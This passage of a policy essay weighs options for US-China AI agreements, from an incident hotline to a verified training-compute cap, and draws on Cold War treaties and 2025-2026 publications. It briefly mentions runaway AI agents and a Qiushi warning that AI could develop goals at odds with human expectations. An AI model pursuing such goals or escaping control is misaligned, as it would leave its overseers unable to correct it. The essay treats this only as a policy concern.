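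Daley suggests agreeing in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on responses short of ending the treaty, such as extra inspections or loss of market access. Experts from the two countries have already started to study verification together. In November, Chinese and Western researchers examined how far the two governments could cooperate on verification (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*).

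### The case that AI limits cannot be verified

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that meaningful verification is "almost impossible" against an adversary, because the same model can go from writing a legal brief to writing a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". (According to a note at the end, Claude largely wrote that part of the article, using ideas from a conversation with one of the authors.) They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would hold American companies to it. They also point out that people evade existing chip controls. In 2025, for instance, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They want the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking tools and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

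Their example of the legal brief is a strong objection to a treaty that regulates what people ask a model to do, but a much weaker one to a cap on training, which inspectors could check by measuring how much computing took place. Their preferred policy of denying China chips also needs verification, because it works only if the United States can find out where exported chips go. Registers of chips and checks on their location would help with either policy.

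Harack, Trager and colleagues are much more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), despite making four pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work. They still think governments could verify rules on data centres after about five years of serious effort. Governments would need to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked.

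But Harack and colleagues also say that governments can't verify such rules today, and nobody has yet built the system they describe. So they disagree with Dodge and Hochberg mainly about what five years of investment could achieve. Both groups agree that detailed rules for AI weapons would be extremely hard to verify, even after those five years. That is a problem for the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, the closest the United States and China have come to a shared limit.

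Dodge and Hochberg's historical argument is partly right. They note that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did too little about it, so better sensors would not have helped. But verification can work against a country that cheats. American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

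Politics also seems to explain much of the variation between treaties. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, although monitoring technology had not got worse. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82 despite the danger of the weapons it bans. Wan and colleagues attribute such gaps to the politics of the negotiations, though they did not measure politics separately and chose the score's weights themselves. Their result gives some support to Dodge and Hochberg's doubts about China, but START was between two governments that had spent more than forty years preparing for war with each other.

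## Should the first AI agreement be a binding treaty or something smaller?

Doubts about verification count much more against some agreements than others. Suppose a government expects to gain G if it cheats and gets away with it, and to lose L if the other side catches it in time. If p is the chance of getting caught, cheating pays when:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If a country has an even chance of getting caught cheating, a loss as large as the gain is enough to deter it. If the chance falls to one in five, the loss has to be four times the gain. Few penalties could outweigh the lasting military lead a country might gain by secretly training a model above an agreed cap. A hotline for reporting runaway AI agents can work with almost no verification, because a country would gain very little by failing to report one.

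Small agreements can also be binding. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon. The agreement bound both governments under international law, but it did not limit missiles and never went to the Senate. Most of the opposition to an AI treaty is to binding limits, and much of it would not apply to an agreement like that.

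### Arguments against binding limits

Dodge and Hochberg think China wants AI arms control partly because it plans to cheat. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would benefit if everyone else slowed down.

Beijing's behaviour since this theory was put forward in July fits it badly. If China wanted a slowdown it could exploit, it should have welcomed the American calls for one in September. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that China rejected them, even though its minister of state security had just published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. But the best-known American plan, Amodei's, came with tighter chip restrictions, so China might still accept a more generous offer and then cheat.

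The alternative Dodge and Hochberg prefer, denying China chips and chipmaking tools, may not work for long. They cite estimates that the half-life of the West's control over these supplies is five to ten years. If so, Washington will have less to offer each year, which is a reason to bargain soon. It could release chips in instalments and stop if China kept inspectors out. China could keep the chips already delivered, but it would gain less by cheating than if it had received them all at once.

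In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) worry more about what the United States would lose. They argue that American leadership in AI is central to national security and that rivals would use any binding limit to catch up or race ahead. They also doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" or "fair" AI means, and fear that a treaty could conflict with American free speech protections.

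The last two objections apply to a treaty about what models may say, but hardly at all to a cap on training compute. The first is harder to answer, because a cap can erase a country's lead without anyone cheating. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead when both countries accept the same cap. American companies would reach the cap and stop, and Chinese companies would reach it about eight months later. Supporters of a cap have to argue that the extra safety is worth more than the lead, or get something from China in exchange. In September, The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* described China as only slightly behind. The United States would lose less by giving up a small lead, but China could also overturn one more easily by cheating.

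McBride and Thierer still think dialogue is wise. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former officials interviewed by Chow (2026) add that Washington can learn about Beijing's advances and weaknesses from talks. That is a reason to talk even for someone who cares only about American advantage, though Chinese officials will also be trying to learn about the US.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, also recommends talks without a signed agreement. Its *AI Dialogue with China* gives two historical warnings. When Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934, the other navies had spent years planning around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention while other countries complied.

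The naval treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention held the United States back less than R Street suggests. The US Navy had not built all the ships that the naval treaties allowed, and Congress did not authorise a fleet of full treaty size until 1934. Japan had to give two years' notice before withdrawing, so its rivals had warning. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. R Street is right that the Soviet Union used the convention as cover for its own programme.

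R Street offers the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as a better model. But even the hotline needed an agreed text. The two governments created it with a memorandum signed in June 1963, and an annex specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the teleprinters each side would supply.

R Street also says that the US Treasury "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". It fears that finance officials will agree to binding metrics because they look like good results for a summit. Bill Bishop's plan would reduce that risk by leaving much of the technical work to the White House's science office, though Bessent would stay in charge.

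### Is an agreement realistic at all?

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis thinks that calls for a deal on AI and biological weapons ignore reality. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), he sets three conditions for any agreement on AI. The parties must see the same danger, agree that they need to act on it, and keep the number of participants small. He would not start at the United Nations, and he says that including companies as equals "risks turning negotiations into seminars".

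Lewis's first condition looks closer to being met than it did when he wrote in August. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that supports a treaty, quotes Xi Jinping as calling for measures to "forestall loss of control". In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further and warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than official policy. Lewis's second condition therefore remains unmet. He thinks China believes it can manage the risks without a pause, and nothing in these statements suggests otherwise.

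Lewis's doubts about biology are partly about verification. Officials who worked on early controls even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. He also describes how the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan based on satellite pictures and a soil sample. Lewis says it suspected biological weapons, though American officials at the time spoke of an ingredient for nerve gas. Inspectors of AI chips would also struggle to tell permitted uses from prohibited ones.

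However, an agreement on AI and biology would not have to cover the equipment. The two governments could compare how they test whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus, and then each improve its own tests. This would require no inspections, but each side would have to avoid teaching the other anything dangerous through its test questions. Lewis himself suggests asking what existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention still need.

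He also blames the difficulty on a lack of practice, saying that decades of unrivalled power have left the United States "unaccustomed to negotiating formal agreements with its opponents". If he is right, a modest agreement would have some value as practice, regardless of what it achieved on AI.

### Shared terms before red lines

Liu Chong would start with vocabulary. He heads a research centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The Korean reporter Choi Heon-kyu, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, summarises Liu's proposal from an account in the South China Morning Post. Liu thinks that AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a fixed line between safe and dangerous systems. He wants the two countries to agree on terms for the risks, then adjust their response as the risk rises or falls. They would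 have to settle three things:

- how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous
- which kinds of behaviour count as a security incident
- when a growing risk means that developers should slow down or stop training.

Neither country would have to share its core technology or adopt the other's industrial policy, and Liu wants the arrangement to survive even if their competition gets worse.

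A sliding scale has an advantage over a fixed limit, because officials can revise one level without reopening the whole agreement. But the third item on Liu's list amounts to a red line. If the two governments agreed that developers must stop training at a certain level of risk, they would still have to decide who judged whether a model had reached it, because a government that rated its own models could always choose the level below.

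Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, since many of the most advanced American models are closed to outsiders. An American negotiator would notice that American companies would have to disclose the most. Lewis says that in talks on conventional weapons, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones.

Researchers have already tried to develop a shared vocabulary. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terms. Seven years after the dialogues began, the Chinese and American governments have announced an incident channel but have not published a definition of an incident. The reports could still save official negotiators some time, because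 they show where Chinese and American experts understand a word differently.

Supporters of small steps disagree about where they should lead. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Liu's colleague Li Yan proposes starting with incident reports and joint rehearsals of extreme scenarios, but she also wants a multilateral framework that could eventually set red lines. A CISS commentary recommends sorting the risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and wider effects on society, then looking for practical work in each group. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the dialogue should also cover the speed of AI development.

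All of them are counting on trust to grow as the talks continue, but it may shrink instead. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent announced that the dialogue existed, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. China called the accusation groundless.

### The case for binding rules soon

The best argument for moving faster is that voluntary promises fail when competition is fiercest, which is when they are most needed. A company that expects its rivals to drop their promises under pressure has reason to drop its own first. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, points out that markets handle the most serious AI risks badly because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

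Judging by the past year, a voluntary slowdown by American and Chinese developers looks unlikely. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because other companies had not made one. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier this year to stress-test each other's public models. They could not conclude even this agreement, although both work under American law, both say they are worried about safety, and they had tested each other's models in 2025.

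Anthropic says that a meaningful pause would need several leading developers in several countries to agree, in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The article expresses doubt that this can happen.

Governments may also have little time left to agree on a treaty. Both sides can gain from a limit while they are unsure who will win, but once one has a decisive lead, it has no reason to sign.

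But a binding treaty does not by itself remove the temptation to cheat. If neither side can check whether the other is complying, each will still suspect that only its own companies are obeying. Negotiators in a hurry can also write a bad number into the text, as would have happened with the seismic threshold proposed in 1960.

This is why early preparation appeals to people who disagree about the treaty itself. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn that AI developers can change global security faster than governments can write rules. Arms Control Today, which published the article, writes in its summary that the organisers of a new initiative want governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together before decisions made now limit later options. The companies would have a conflict of interest.

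Preparation can begin before countries choose a final agreement. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three ways to govern dangerous AI: stopping its spread, limits that countries verify, and a single international project with a monopoly. They concluded that it was too soon to say which was most feasible, but that several policies would help under all three. Part of the preparation is getting to know people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes American researchers who went to Shanghai and Beijing before a summit to test ideas and build relationships. Such contacts would help with a hotline as much as with a full treaty.

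### What each option requires

| Option | Trust | Verification | American approval | Staff for each country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Each side must expect honest answers | Practice messages | President | About 7 to negotiate and 10 to run it |
| Shared testing practice | Enough to discuss dangerous capabilities | None for methods; repeat tests for results | President | 5 to 10, plus existing government testers |
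| Political commitment | High, because nobody checks | None required | President | About 10 for a few months |
| Framework treaty with later protocols | Enough to keep negotiating | Reports at first, perhaps inspections later | Usually the Senate or Congress, again for each major protocol | 15 to 25, and a new team for each protocol |
| Full treaty with limits | Low if inspections work, very high if they do not | Inspections, chip registers and monitoring | Senate or Congress | About 45 to negotiate, and 100 or more to inspect and analyse |

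No government has published staffing plans for any of these, so the numbers are rough estimates. Even a hotline needs seven people: a lead negotiator, a treaty lawyer, an interpreter, two engineers, an intelligence analyst and someone from the defence ministry. Keeping two duty officers on at all hours takes 336 hours of work a week. That is 8.4 people working 40 hours each, or about ten allowing for holidays and training. The estimates for a full treaty are based on the 44 Americans in the final START delegation and the 100 or so inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

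On these figures, a hotline needs about a sixth as many negotiators as a full treaty and about a ninth as many people overall, and the largest reduction is in inspectors. The seven negotiators still need the same skills as those on a bigger delegation, and a country with only one lawyer who understands both arms control and AI will want her on every team. The United States and the Soviet Union divided the work in 1971 by having specialists attached to the SALT delegations draft the agreement on nuclear accidents.

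A political commitment takes more work than it appears to. The text may take only an afternoon to write, but officials then have to work out what it requires. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI needed almost no drafting, but Bessent gave three versions of it, and each would require a different set of military orders.

Small and large agreements differ more in the domestic approval they need than in the staff they need. An American president can set up a hotline alone. But under the law that created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a president who wants to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way needs either a treaty or an act of Congress. Congress approved the SALT I freeze on missiles by an ordinary majority vote in 1972. Lawyers would disagree about whether AI chips count as armaments, but a president who agreed to a training cap without Congress would make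 it easier for the next president to cancel it.

In a framework treaty, governments first agree on general duties and regular meetings, and leave the fight over specific limits to later protocols. The ozone convention of 1985 required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. However, each new protocol gives a reluctant government another chance to refuse. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which was supposed to give force to the climate convention of 1992.

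### Do small steps lead to treaties?

From 1973, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact tried to negotiate cuts in their armies in central Europe. Fifteen years of talks produced no agreement, partly because the two sides disputed how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had.

A more modest effort went better. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which was not legally binding, 35 states promised to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead. This was a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces. In Stockholm in 1986, the same states lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and doubled the notice to six weeks, and each accepted up to three inspections a year that it could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in the summer of 1987. Talks on conventional weapons opened in March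 1989, and in November 1990 a group of 22 states signed a binding treaty that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft and provided for inspections.

The earlier steps probably made the treaty quicker to write, because officers on both sides had already carried out inspections and learned what information to exchange. Those steps do not explain why Moscow agreed to the treaty. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending, and in December 1988 he announced large reductions without waiting for NATO. With a different Soviet leader, the inspections might have gone on for years without leading to limits.

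Small agreements between the United States and China have a less encouraging record. In 1998 the two countries agreed that their armed forces would hold regular talks on safety at sea. In 2014 they added voluntary rules for encounters between ships and aircraft and for announcing major military activities. None of this has led to a treaty limiting either country's forces. China suspended the maritime talks in 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. These small steps may still have prevented some collisions, but Beijing dropped them when relations were worst.

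Politics explains much of the contrast. By the late 1980s, Moscow wanted lower military spending and better relations with the West, while Beijing has been building up its forces and objects to American patrols near its coast. The agreements were also designed differently. The Helsinki states had agreed to meet again and review what they had done, and the Stockholm conference grew out of one of those reviews. The maritime agreement created meetings about safety, with no plan for anything larger.

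The United States and China could copy the European design without promising a treaty. They could agree now to review the AI incident channel after a year and decide then whether to add advance notice of large training runs. China could still refuse to add it, but American negotiators would have a year to work out what to offer in exchange.
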